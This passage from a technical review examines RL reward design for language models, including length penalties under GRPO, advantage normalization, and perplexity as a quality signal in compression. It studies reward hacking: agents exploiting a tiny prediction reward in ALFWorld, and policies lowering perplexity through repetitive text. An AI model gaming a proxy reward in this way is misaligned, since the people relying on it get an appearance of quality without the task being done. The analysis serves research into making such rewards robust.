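All three runs with a positive w collapsed, as did one of the two runs with w = 0. The run that survived used 59% fewer tokens than the starting model and lost 4.4 points of accuracy. A run with no length term in its reward kept accuracy at 88.8% after 1,000 steps and shortened its answers by 26%, so part of the saving in every run probably did not come from the length reward.

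At step 400, every run was within two points of the starting accuracy, and the four that later collapsed had already cut their token use by 30% to 50%. Anyone who stopped training there would have reported a success. Arora and Zanette's results came from 100 steps, although a step may not cover the same amount of data in the two studies.

The researchers conclude that a continuous length penalty on wrong answers causes collapse, however small the penalty is, and that removing the penalty is necessary but not sufficient for stable training. Their data support the second conclusion better than the first.

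### Does the explanation hold?

One difficulty is the sign of the penalty. The reward as printed gives a wrong answer

−w × (1 − ℓ/M)

where ℓ is its length and M is the limit of 8,192 tokens. With w at 0.10, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earns −0.088 and one of 7,000 tokens earns −0.015, so this formula pays wrong answers for being longer. The theoretical analysis in the same paper assumes the opposite, a reward of −w × ℓ. The appendix doesn't settle the matter. Its list of exact formulas repeats the printed version for all three positive weights, while its proof assumes that the reward falls with length.

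If the runs used the printed formula, w pushed wrong answers to be longer and can't have shortened them directly. The timing of the collapses fits this reading, because runs with larger weights collapsed later. The researchers mark the start of collapse at step 600 with w at 0.01, step 800 with 0.05 and step 1,000 with 0.10. Three runs would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the researchers attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training. Still, the simplest account under the printed formula is that the bonus for short correct answers, which all five runs shared, caused all four collapses.

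Two of the study's other runs give conflicting evidence on whether collapse comes from favouring short wrong answers. One subtracted 0.3 × ℓ/M from every answer's reward, right or wrong, which favoured short wrong answers over long ones. It ended at 68.0% with 561 tokens, the shortest output of any run. The other used GRPO-LEAD, a published reward (unrelated to LEAD) that gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length. It collapsed too, to 55.8% with 1,005 tokens. The researchers count eight collapses among the eight methods with a length signal on wrong answers and one among the six without. By its printed formula, GRPO-LEAD belongs in the second group, which makes the counts seven of seven and two of seven.

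The second difficulty is that the proof that advantages diverge is flawed. The researchers argue that when all the answers in a group are wrong and their lengths converge, the standard deviation approaches zero and the advantages grow without limit. But for a group of two, they also derive an advantage of exactly 1 in size, which is correct for any two different lengths. If the lengths differ by 2 tokens, each is 1 token from the mean and the standard deviation is 1. If they differ by 2,000, both figures are 1,000. The proof in the appendix gets unlimited growth only by shrinking the standard deviation while keeping the gap between the two lengths fixed, which is impossible.

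Larger groups have a ceiling as well. In a group of n answers, the normalized scores add up to 0 and their squares add up to n. If one score is a, the others add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(n − 1). Therefore

a² + a²/(n − 1) ≤ n

which simplifies to a² ≤ n − 1. No advantage can exceed √(n − 1), or 3.87 in a group of 16. (Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n, which lowers the ceiling to 3.75.)

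A weaker claim is still true, that the push toward shorter answers doesn't shrink as the differences in length shrink. Four correct answers of 549, 550, 551 and 552 tokens get the same advantages as answers of 400, 500, 600 and 700. A difference of three tokens is noise, but the update reinforces the shortest answer as strongly as if it had saved 300. Without the division, the push would fade as the lengths converged. This can explain why a model keeps shortening its answers, but not the "explosive gradient spikes" that the researchers describe. One of their own monitoring figures also fits badly with explosions. About 200 steps before accuracy fell, more than half the groups in collapsing runs had no spread in reward, and such groups produce no update.

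It is also unclear how a weight of 0.01 could have had much effect. In a group with both right and wrong answers and a standard deviation of about 0.45, increasing the length from 0 to 8,192 tokens changes a wrong answer's advantage by only 0.02. The brevity bonus changes a correct answer's advantage by 0.67 over the same range. The small weight has a large effect only in groups where every answer is wrong. The researchers calculate that these make up 2.8% of groups on questions the model gets right 20% of the time, and almost none on questions it gets right 70% of the time.

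Finally, five runs can't show much about w. One of the two runs with w at zero collapsed, which is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true collapse rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. All three of the other runs collapsed, which is compatible with any rate above about 30%. If w made no difference and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, there would still be a 40% chance that the survivor was one of the two runs at zero. The five runs do show that collapse can happen without any length term on wrong answers, and they suggest that it is common in this set-up, which used a single small model. The researchers acknowledge that they had few seeds, since each run took about 48 GPU-hours.

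### A small prediction reward that took over

Stronger evidence for the cancellation comes from a reward that has nothing to do with cost. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (not the Wang who developed FBS), trained language-model agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. A completed task earned 10 and a failed one 0. At every step, the agent also predicted some features of its next observation and earned λ times the change in its prediction accuracy since the previous step. Over an episode, these changes add up to the last accuracy minus the first, so with λ at 0.1 the prediction reward could never total more than 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

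It was enough to make training collapse. In the main comparison, a 4-billion-parameter model ended with a success rate of 49.5% without the prediction reward and 1.0% with it. GRPO compared four attempts at each task, and early in training all four often failed. They then received the same task reward, so most of the remaining variation came from the prediction term, and its weight λ cancelled when GRPO normalized the rewards. Training favoured predictable behaviour, which reduced successes and so produced more groups in which every attempt failed. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that tries to minimize surprise doesn't simply sit in a dark room. The collapsed agents did something similar, using all 50 steps and predicting perfectly without completing any tasks.

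Wang then varied λ over 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1 in size, with no trend, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. (A group of four would normally have a ceiling of 1.73. This software pools the scores from every step of the four attempts, up to 200 in all, which raises the ceiling to about 14.)

The most convincing result came from turning off the division by the group's standard deviation while still subtracting the group's mean. Agents trained this way with the prediction reward reached 51.6%, compared with 52.6% without it, so the reward no longer did harm but didn't help either. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Timing also mattered, as a run that had already collapsed did not recover when the division was turned off 70 steps later.

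The cancellation explains only part of the collapse. In another run, Wang replaced the prediction signal with random numbers that varied as much but were outside the agent's influence. Success fell to 23.4%, well below the baseline but far from zero. Amplified noise is therefore harmful by itself, but the total collapses occurred only when the policy could raise the small reward without doing the task. A length penalty meets that condition because a model can always write less.

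The reward also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which varied within the same groups. So λ cancels cleanly only if the prediction term varies much more than the penalty, and the logs didn't separate the two. However, the baseline agents, which had the same penalty and the same division, did not collapse.

### Weights that don't act in one direction

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) encountered a different problem with weights in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*. Their method, JET, teaches a model to stop reasoning once it has enough to answer. For each question, the model writes three full answers. The software then cuts each one short at three points and prompts the model for a final answer at each point, which gives a group of 12 answers, three full and nine shortened. The reward is a weighted sum of accuracy, format and length scores, and only correct answers earn the length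 score.

The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average results on five maths benchmarks, ordered by increasing emphasis on length. The starting model scored 58.9% and used 4,765 tokens.

| Length weight | Accuracy weight | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 60.3% | 4,482 |

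Answers were shortest when the length and accuracy weights were nearly equal. The two runs with the length weight well below or well above the accuracy weight produced much longer answers, longer even than the run with no length reward. Giving brevity more weight can never make the best policy's answers longer, so the cause must be the training or chance.

Han and colleagues blame mismatched scales. They say the accuracy score jumps between 0 and 1 while the length score varies continuously over a smaller range, so accuracy dominates the update even when its weight is lower. Scales can mismatch in this way, but theirs don't under the published settings. With those constants, the length score runs from 0.05 for the longest correct answer to 1.19 for the shortest, a wider range than the accuracy score has. At weights of 1.5 for length and 1.0 for accuracy, and leaving the format score aside,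 the shortest correct answer scores about 2.8, the longest about 1.1 and a wrong one 0. That reward should strongly favor short answers. The table has one result per setting and no measure of variation between repeated runs, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

When the same study also gave the length score to wrong answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.2%, as one would expect, but the answers grew from 2,710 tokens to 4,658 instead of collapsing. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so we don't know what would have happened later. Still, the results suggest that rewarding short wrong answers can harm training in more than one way.

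### Changing how GRPO computes the advantage

If the division causes the problem, the fix belongs in the optimizer rather than the reward, and researchers have tried several. The table shows the effect of each on the shortest of four correct answers, whose lengths are 400, 500, 600 and 700, with λ set to 0.0001. The "batch" is all the groups used in one update.

| Rule | Advantage at the start | With the weight cut tenfold | With lengths one token apart |
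|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Subtract the group's mean, don't divide | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| Divide by the batch's spread (here 0.4) | 0.038 | 0.0038 | 0.0004 |
| Normalize correctness and length separately (length weight 0.1) | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Cap the weight so that no correct answer is discouraged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Leaving out the division** restores the weight's effect, and it rescued the ALFWorld agents, but it failed in a different experiment. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, using a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the model produced the right format 76.3% of the time with standard GRPO and 0% of the time without the division. This is probably because the division helps the model learn a small reward at all. When the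 answers in a group are equally correct, the division stretches the differences in format to full size. The same stretching makes a length term dangerous, so whether the division helps depends on whether the developer wants the model to maximize the small reward.

**Normalizing each reward separately** is the method that Liu and colleagues propose, under the name GDPO. It has three steps:

1. Within each group, subtract the mean from each type of reward and divide by that type's own standard deviation.
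2. Multiply each normalized score by its weight and add the results.
3. Normalize these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more types of reward doesn't make the updates larger.

In an all-correct group, the correctness scores are all zero after step 1, and the length scores are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Step 2 multiplies the length scores by the length weight. Step 3 divides the scores in every group by the same number, the batch's spread, so the weight usually doesn't cancel, and the all-correct group's scores stay reduced relative to those of mixed groups. But if every group in the batch were all-correct, the spread would be proportional to the length weight, and the weight would cancel again.

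Liu and colleagues compared this with GRPO on competition maths, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 and the share of answers over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% over | 23.1%, 10.8% over | 29.4%, 6.5% over |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% over | 50.2%, 2.1% over | 53.1%, 0.2% over |
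| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% over | 54.6%, 2.5% over | 56.9%, 0.1% over |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, though none of the models regained its original accuracy on this benchmark. The smallest model's correctness began to decline after about 400 of the 500 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Even with separate normalization, the length weight was hard to use, because the length reward was so easy that the 7-billion-parameter model earned it at almost any weight. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed that model's share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect.

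With separate normalization, the push still doesn't fade as lengths converge, as the last column of the table of rules shows. This may be why separate normalization did worse in ALFWorld. When Wang normalized the prediction reward separately and capped its contribution at λ, two runs avoided collapse but finished at 27.9% and 32.1% in the final tests, below comparable agents without the prediction reward. Wei and colleagues also argue that no fixed weight can follow the right balance between brevity and correctness, however the rewards are normalized, because that balance shifts during training.

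**Dividing by the batch's spread** is a smaller change. *TRiMS* (Bian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the group's mean as the baseline but divides by the standard deviation of all the rewards in the batch, so a group with tiny differences gets tiny advantages. The method was designed for a different case, since the paper's reward has no length term. Answers are scored only as right or wrong, and the software cuts them off at 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. Early in training, this often leaves one correct answer among 16. Standard GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.75, the most the software allows. Dividing by the batch's spread halved the maximum to 1.88.

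With the standard division, reward dropped sharply near step 280, and accuracy on AMC, another set of competition problems, fell below 5% at one point. With division by the batch's spread, accuracy stayed above 10%, though 10% is still far below the 71.1% that the finished 1.5-billion-parameter model scored. The full method cut that model's tokens by 83.5% and raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 47.9% to 51.1%, but an unknown part of these changes is due to truncation. Bian and colleagues discard all-correct and all-wrong groups before each update, so their experiments don't test the groups in which λ cancels.

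**Capping the weight** keeps long correct answers from getting negative advantages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, do this by recalculating λ for every group. They first estimate the length at which the model is most likely to be right, and penalize only correct answers that exceed it. Write d for an answer's excess tokens, with d = 0 for wrong answers. A correct answer then earns 1 − λd and a wrong one 0, so the group's mean is

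(1 − share wrong) − λ × (mean d)

The longest correct answer must earn at least this much, which requires

λ ≤ (share wrong) / (largest d − mean d)

and the method sets λ to the largest value allowed. In a group with one wrong answer and three correct ones with excesses of 0, 100 and 300 tokens, the mean excess is 100 and the cap is 0.25/200, or 0.00125. The rewards are 1, 0.875, 0.625 and 0. Their mean is 0.625, so the longest correct answer gets an advantage of exactly zero, and training neither reinforces nor discourages it. In their best cases, Hu and colleagues report 52.6% shorter output with improved accuracy, and a relative gain of 16.6% in accuracy on AIME 2025.

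When every answer in a group is correct, the share wrong is zero and so is the cap. The method then applies no pressure to shorten answers to questions the model always gets right, even though those answers could probably be shortened the most. No other choice of λ would avoid this without giving some correct answers negative advantages. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so if none may be negative, all must be zero. An optimizer that uses the group's mean as its baseline can therefore shorten answers in an all-correct group only by discouraging some correct ones. Under the cap, answers to those questions get shorter only if the model carries over what it learns from questions it still sometimes gets wrong.

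## How much quality loss does perplexity miss?

The penalty protects a model only if L rises when the model gets worse, however carefully an engineer sets the reward's weights. In the simplest case, the scored text is fixed and the policy controls only how the model computes, such as which layers it skips or how many bits it keeps per weight. This policy can't lower perplexity by changing the text, as a policy that writes its own text can. But it can still damage the model in ways that barely raise perplexity, and the reward hardly penalizes that damage.

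### How damage disappears in the average

Suppose the scored text is a 200-token solution to a maths problem, with a perplexity of 2.00 under the full model. One token is the digit that decides the answer, and the full model gives it a probability of 0.9. With some layers skipped, the model gives the correct digit 0.3 and a wrong digit 0.6, while its other 199 predictions stay the same. A model that always writes its most probable token now gets the problem wrong. The digit's NLL rises by ln 3, or 1.10, but the average over 200 tokens rises by only 0.0055, and perplexity goes from 2.00 to 2.01. With α = β and L measured in NLL, saving 0.6% of the compute outweighs the penalty for the mistake. If each of the other tokens had become 0.6% more probable, the average wouldn't have risen.

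Longer texts dilute the damage further. In a 10,000-token document, perhaps 20 tokens depend on a fact stated near the beginning, and the model can predict the rest from the last few sentences. If the model loses access to that fact and each of those 20 tokens becomes a hundred times less probable, perplexity rises by only 0.9%. One response is to examine the decisive tokens separately. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) compares pairs of prompts that differ in a few pivotal tokens and checks whether those tokens account for the difference in perplexity.

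Compression usually disturbs many predictions slightly instead of ruining one, so gains on some tokens offset losses on others. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, plotted the change in each token's log-likelihood when they quantized a model, and the changes looked like symmetric noise around zero. Such noise leaves perplexity the same however large it is, because perplexity depends only on the average log-likelihood. Dutta and colleagues caution that it isn't clear how well the noise analogy describes real compression.

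In practice, perplexity usually rises, but more slowly than the number of changed predictions. If the text were sampled from the full model, each possible next token would appear with the full model's probability p, and its NLL would rise by log(p/q), where q is the compressed model's probability. The expected rise in NLL at each position would then be the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, which is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. This sum is smallest when the models agree, and near a minimum a smooth function grows with the square of the disturbance. The gap between the two most probable tokens shifts in direct proportion to the disturbance. Halving a small disturbance therefore roughly halves the number of tokens whose top choice changes but cuts the expected rise in NLL to about a quarter.

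*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) confirmed the pattern on 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was nearly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, with a constant between 0.13 and 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A divergence of 0.01, which would raise perplexity by about 1% on text sampled from the full model, changes the top choice at between 1.3% and 5.7% of positions. That is about three to eleven tokens in a 200-token answer, though many of these changes swap one acceptable word for another.

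Compression can even lower perplexity on text written by people, if it happens to shift probability toward the words the writers chose. It can also lower perplexity by making the model less confident. Suppose every position in a text has two plausible tokens. The full model gives its top token a probability of 0.95 and is right 75% of the time, so its perplexity is 2.20. A compressed version gives its top token 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. Its perplexity is 1.84, so it looks better despite making more mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) finds that perplexity favours a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen enough to match. It also proves that if a Transformer of a certain type predicts at least one text accurately and confidently, there must be another text that has very low perplexity but that the model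 gets wrong. The proof does not establish how often a user would meet such a text.

### When the scored text leaves out the failure

In multiple-choice training, the quality term may cover only the correct option, as it does in FBS. Suppose the full model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the first is correct. After compression, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05. The correct option's NLL is unchanged, so the penalty is zero, but the model now picks the second option. Conversely, if the correct option falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the NLL rises by 0.41 even though the model still picks that option.

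Teacher forcing also hides errors that build up when the model writes freely. Suppose the compressed model would make a serious mistake at 0.5% of positions. Under teacher forcing, each mistake affects only one token. If mistakes were independent, a model writing freely would produce 200 tokens without a serious mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. Real answers should do somewhat better, because Felicio found that changed tokens cluster together, which leaves more answers without any, and because a model can sometimes correct its own errors.

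The direct evidence suggests that errors build up, but it is inconclusive. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in which the second part often builds on the model's first answer. Quantization lowered Llama 2 70B's score by about 5% overall and by up to 10% on the second part. The second part is also harder, which could by itself explain the larger drop.

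A third gap comes from the choice of text. Developers often measure perplexity on WikiText-2, which consists of Wikipedia articles. A compressed model can still predict encyclopedia prose well even if it has become worse at closing brackets or carrying digits. A low L then means only that the compression preserved the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text.

### Code scores in FBS

FBS shows the last problem in practice. The table lists perplexity, MMLU accuracy, and pass rates on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval-X and MBPP, for three thresholds of Wang's gate. The "No skipping" version has Wang's added preview and phrase-grouping modules but no gate.

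| Version | Layers skipped | Perplexity | MMLU | HumanEval-X | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 6.40 | 55.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| FBS, no skipping | 0% | 6.25 | 56.4% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 15–17% | 6.18 | 56.7% | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Threshold 0.8 | 30–36% | 6.20 | 56.6% | 46.0% | 46.1% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 52–55% | 6.25 | 55.9% | 43.6% | 44.0% |

The skip shares are ranges because the perplexity and code results come from separate sweeps. At a threshold of 0.8, the gate skipped 36% of layers in the perplexity sweep and 30% in the code sweep. At 0.7, it skipped 55% and 52%.

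Between those two thresholds, perplexity rises by 0.05, or 0.8%. HumanEval-X falls by 2.4 points and MBPP by 2.1, about 5% of each score. Perplexity at the aggressive setting is still better than the unmodified model's, although HumanEval-X is now slightly below it. That comparison flatters skipping, because the added modules had improved the model before the gate skipped anything. A fairer one is with the version that has the modules but no skipping. It has the same perplexity of 6.25 and scores 1.9 points higher on HumanEval-X and 1.5 higher on MBPP. So no conversion table could turn a perplexity of 6.25 into a code score. (Later training also changed the preview module, so skipping isn't the only difference between the two versions.)

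The reward would have been higher at the aggressive setting if the training text had behaved like the evaluation text. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 saves another 8% of the baseline compute and raises the average NLL by 0.008. With equal weights, the saving adds 0.08 to the reward and the higher NLL subtracts 0.008. If L is measured in perplexity instead, the penalty is 0.05, which is still smaller than the gain. Nothing in the reward depended on code, because all the training questions came from MMLU and CMMLU.

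Another of Wang's experiments fits the idea that a few tokens account for much of the quality loss. Wang made the gate more cautious around line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and similar tokens until the structure they opened was closed. The HumanEval-X score rose from 46.2% to 47.0%, while the share of skipped layers fell from 36% to 30%. Less skipping alone doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the ordinary gate scored 46.0% when it skipped 30%. Differences of about one point could be noise, and Wang gives no error bars for these tables. The drop at the aggressive setting is more convincing because it appears on both code benchmarks. Wang acknowledges that a likelihood-based signal can sacrifice the wrong aspects of quality, and advises against the most aggressive settings for code and other strict formats.

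### Compressed models with unchanged scores

Research on model compression found similar problems without reinforcement learning. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark for compressed models, assembled from existing datasets. Felicio cites the paper among several studies in which perplexity and accuracy hid differences between compression methods.

Dutta and colleagues then showed that many answers can change while accuracy stays nearly the same. They tested six ways of quantizing Llama 2 and Yi chat models and counted "flips", answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only one method, which kept weights at 8 bits and activations at 16, caused a negligible number of flips. In the test closest to layer skipping, they removed the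 last layers of a 13-billion-parameter model. Flips rose almost linearly as more layers were removed, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed at first.

Damage can correct about as many answers as it spoils because a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers. On MMLU, the average gap between Llama 2 70B's top two options was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose 30 right answers and change about 53 wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers became correct, it would gain 26, and accuracy would go from 60.0% to 59.6% with 56 flips.

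Whether flips matter depends on the use. Dutta and colleagues accept that someone who needs only the benchmark's average loses almost nothing. For open-ended answers, they rely on MT-Bench scores and their own reading of the responses. All six quantized versions of Llama 2 70B scored below the original, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. But one quantized version of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 above its original, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. Noise of that size makes any single loss uncertain, though six losses out of six are harder to explain by noise. When they compared responses by hand, they found that the 4-bit model followed instructions less reliably and made more errors, though they call this assessment subjective.

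Most of this evidence concerns accuracy, not perplexity. Studies that measure both perplexity and a wide range of abilities would be a better test. The FBS table is a small example.

### A reward for beating the baseline

Some rewards go further than treating low perplexity as harmless and pay for it. Gautam and Jha (2026), in *RAMP*, trained a policy to choose the number of bits for each of 224 weight matrices in Llama 2 7B. After each complete set of choices, they quantized the model, measured its perplexity on WikiText-2 and added two terms. With P for the quantized model's perplexity and P₀ for the original's, the quality term as printed is

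10 × (1 − P/P₀) if P is at or below P₀

−5 × (P/P₀ − 1) if P is above P₀

The printed coefficients reward improvement twice as heavily as they penalize degradation, although the accompanying text describes the reverse. A perplexity 1% below the original's adds 0.10 to the reward, and one 1% above subtracts 0.05. A policy that produced the two results equally often would average +0.025, so the printed version favours gambling on quality over matching the original every time, which would earn zero. Swapping the coefficients to fit the text would change that average to −0.025 and discourage the gamble.

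The term for bits has a similar problem. It is zero up to an average of 4.0 bits, −2 × (average − 4.0) from there to 4.25, and −20 × (average − 4.25)² beyond that. Gautam and Jha call this a cliff that punishes large overruns. As printed, though, the penalty reaches 0.50 at 4.25 bits, drops to 0.002 at 4.26, and doesn't return to 0.50 until about 4.41. A policy at the 4.25-bit limit could therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by using slightly more bits. The formulas may contain misprints. The reported model averages 3.65 bits, so the search evidently didn't settle between 4.25 and 4.41.

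Giving a bonus for perplexity below the baseline is risky even when the coefficients are the right way round. Rounding weights gives a model no new knowledge, so a fall in perplexity most likely means a better fit to the scoring text or a correction of overconfidence, as in the two-token example. A search that tries 200 allocations on one text will tend to find any that happen to suit that text. The bonus can then favor an allocation that damages the model elsewhere. FBS avoids this bonus by replacing negative losses with zero.

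In RAMP's reported results, the bonus probably didn't matter. None of the final models beat its original:

| Model | Original perplexity | RAMP perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.51 | 5.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.85 | 4.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.23 | 6.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.45 | 5.56 |

If every allocation the policy tries is worse than the original, only the coefficient on degradation has any effect. With that coefficient at 5, quality loss lowers the final Llama 2 7B model's reward by less than 0.03. Raising the average from 4.0 to 4.1 bits would lower it by 0.20, as much as a 4% rise in perplexity would. That is a surprisingly small penalty for quality loss in a reward that Gautam and Jha call "quality-first".

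RAMP's evaluation can miss the same quality losses as its reward. It uses WikiText-2 for the training signal, for calibrating the quantization and for the headline results. Gautam and Jha compared reward designs by speed, stability and final perplexity, which can't show whether a design exploits perplexity. Their independent checks were four sets of commonsense and science questions, on which the quantized 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.6%, against 63.9% for the original. This suggests little loss on multiple-choice questions, but such questions can miss losses on other tasks. FBS scored above the unmodified model on MMLU at the same setting where its code scores dropped, and RAMP has no comparable test of code, mathematics or long answers.

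### What could replace perplexity?

Perplexity is still a finely graded training signal that is fast to compute and works on any text. According to Gautam and Jha, the standard WikiText-2 test takes three to five minutes. Accuracy on one question stays the same until the answer changes, but NLL changes with a slight decline in quality before then, which gives a policy something to learn from.

Perplexity often ranks models correctly. In the RAMP results, perplexity and average accuracy on the question sets rank four versions of Llama 2 7B in the same order. In Wang's threshold sweep, every setting with higher perplexity has a lower MMLU score. But perplexity changed so little in that sweep that it would have almost no effect on a reward with ordinary weights. A larger β would help with this kind of damage, but not with damage that doesn't show up in the scored text.

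The main alternatives compare the compressed model's predictions with the full model's, using measures such as KL divergence and total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities). The table applies both measures to four invented cases, each at a single token. In the last case, the correct option's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.45, overtaking a rival that falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

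| Case | Rise in NLL | KL divergence | Total variation | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival option overtakes | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 | right → wrong |
| Confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.30 | stays right |
| The decisive digit goes wrong | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 | right → wrong |
| The correct option overtakes | −0.41 | 0.07 | 0.15 | wrong → right |

Unlike the change in NLL, the two distances reflect the rival's rise. They also can't be negative, so a gain on one token can't offset a loss on another, and there is no bonus for beating the baseline. But they penalize improvements, and both are larger for the harmless loss of confidence than for the rival's overtaking. Averaging still dilutes them, so the wrong digit adds only 0.004 to the mean KL divergence over the 200-token solution.

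Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. In Felicio's data, the share of changed top choices was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases, so a total variation of 0.02 means that about 2% of top choices changed. KL divergence can't be converted this way because its average depends heavily on whether a few tokens account for most of the disturbance, as they do in maths solutions. Felicio also compared pairs of compressed models whose shares of changed choices differed by at least 10%. When the models and texts differed, KL ranked 10.8% of pairs in the wrong order and total variation 1.3%. Within one model and one text, KL misranked only 0.2%. Rewards normally involve comparisons within one model and one text, so KL's weakness matters more when comparing published results than when training a policy.

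Counting changed answers is more concrete, and Dutta and colleagues recommend it alongside KL divergence. On MMLU, the two measures ranked compressed models almost identically (rank correlation 0.98). But counting requires questions with definite answers, and like accuracy, it misses damage that isn't quite enough to change an answer.

Task accuracy comes closest to what developers want, but it is slow to measure, and training requires thousands of such measurements. It is also noisy. If 5% of answers flip on a 1,000-question test, chance alone can easily move accuracy by a point in either direction, so a real one-point loss may go unnoticed.

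However, none of these distances can substitute for measuring accuracy. Felicio compressed Gemma 3 4B with two pruning methods, which delete some of a model's weights, so that both versions had a KL divergence of 0.10 on GSM8K. The share of changed top choices was also nearly the same, but one method lowered GSM8K accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

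## How can a policy lower perplexity without doing better?

Unlike a layer-skipping gate, a policy that writes text can often change the text that perplexity is measured on or the context before it. Some rewards score the policy's output for fluency, so the policy can get a higher reward by writing something easier to predict. Others score a fixed reference answer after the policy has written some reasoning. The policy can't change that answer, but it controls everything before it in the scoring model's input.

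### Why repetitive text scores well

Repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a sentence averages an NLL of 3 bits per token the first time it appears, which is a perplexity of 8 (2 to the power of the NLL in bits). Each later copy averages only 0.2 bits, because the scoring model can predict the tokens by continuing the pattern. Ten copies together then average 0.48 bits, a perplexity of 1.39, and more copies would lower it further. A reward for low perplexity therefore encourages the policy to keep repeating the sentence.

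In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) measured this in text from GPT-2, a small early language model. The paper is about sampling from a model, not training one, but its samples show what text looks like at different perplexities. The four texts below all continue the same passage about the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing.

| Writer | NLL per token (bits) | Perplexity | Text |
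|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, only the likeliest words | 1.47 | 2.8 | One sentence about a cipher, over and over |
| GPT-2, same setting | 1.89 | 3.7 | Runs of nearly identical sentences |
| A person | 5.29 | 39 | A coherent account |
| GPT-2, any word allowed | 6.34 | 81 | Incoherent, with broken sentences |

A reward for low perplexity would rank the endless loop first and put the person's text below both repetitive ones.

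Basu and colleagues found that the share of repeated words fell almost linearly as the NLL rose, and that the sampling method made little difference. Repetition of long phrases nearly disappeared somewhere between 2.5 and 3 bits. When sampling was too restrictive, the NLL kept falling as the text grew longer and more repetitive. When it was too loose, the NLL kept rising and the text lost coherence. They call these the boredom trap and the confusion trap. Their method avoids both by adjusting the number of candidate words after each token to hold the NLL near a target. They asked 43 people to rate texts generated with targets of 2.5, 3, 4 and 5 bits, and the texts at 3 bits scored best for fluency, coherence and overall quality.

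A perplexity of 3 bits was best for GPT-2's text, but it isn't best for text in general. A reward that aimed for 3 bits instead of the lowest possible value would heavily penalize the person's text, which averaged 5.29 bits.

In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) traced confident passages from a 6.9-billion-parameter model back to its training data. Some of the model's outputs got stuck in loops, which had "surprisingly low" perplexity even without the preceding text as context. They noted this in passing and gave one example. They also found that a sensible phrase, "a sudden influx of fast neutrons", had a perplexity above 4,000 when scored by itself.

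### What policies did with fluency rewards

Text can be predictable without being repetitive, for example by using stock phrases. In *The Summary Loop*, Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles within a word limit, without example summaries. The reward was 5 × coverage + fluency. To measure coverage, they blanked out up to 15 keywords in the article and counted how many more of them a second model could fill in after reading the summary. Fluency was the summary's log-probability under a language model tuned on news, rescaled to run roughly from 0 to 1.

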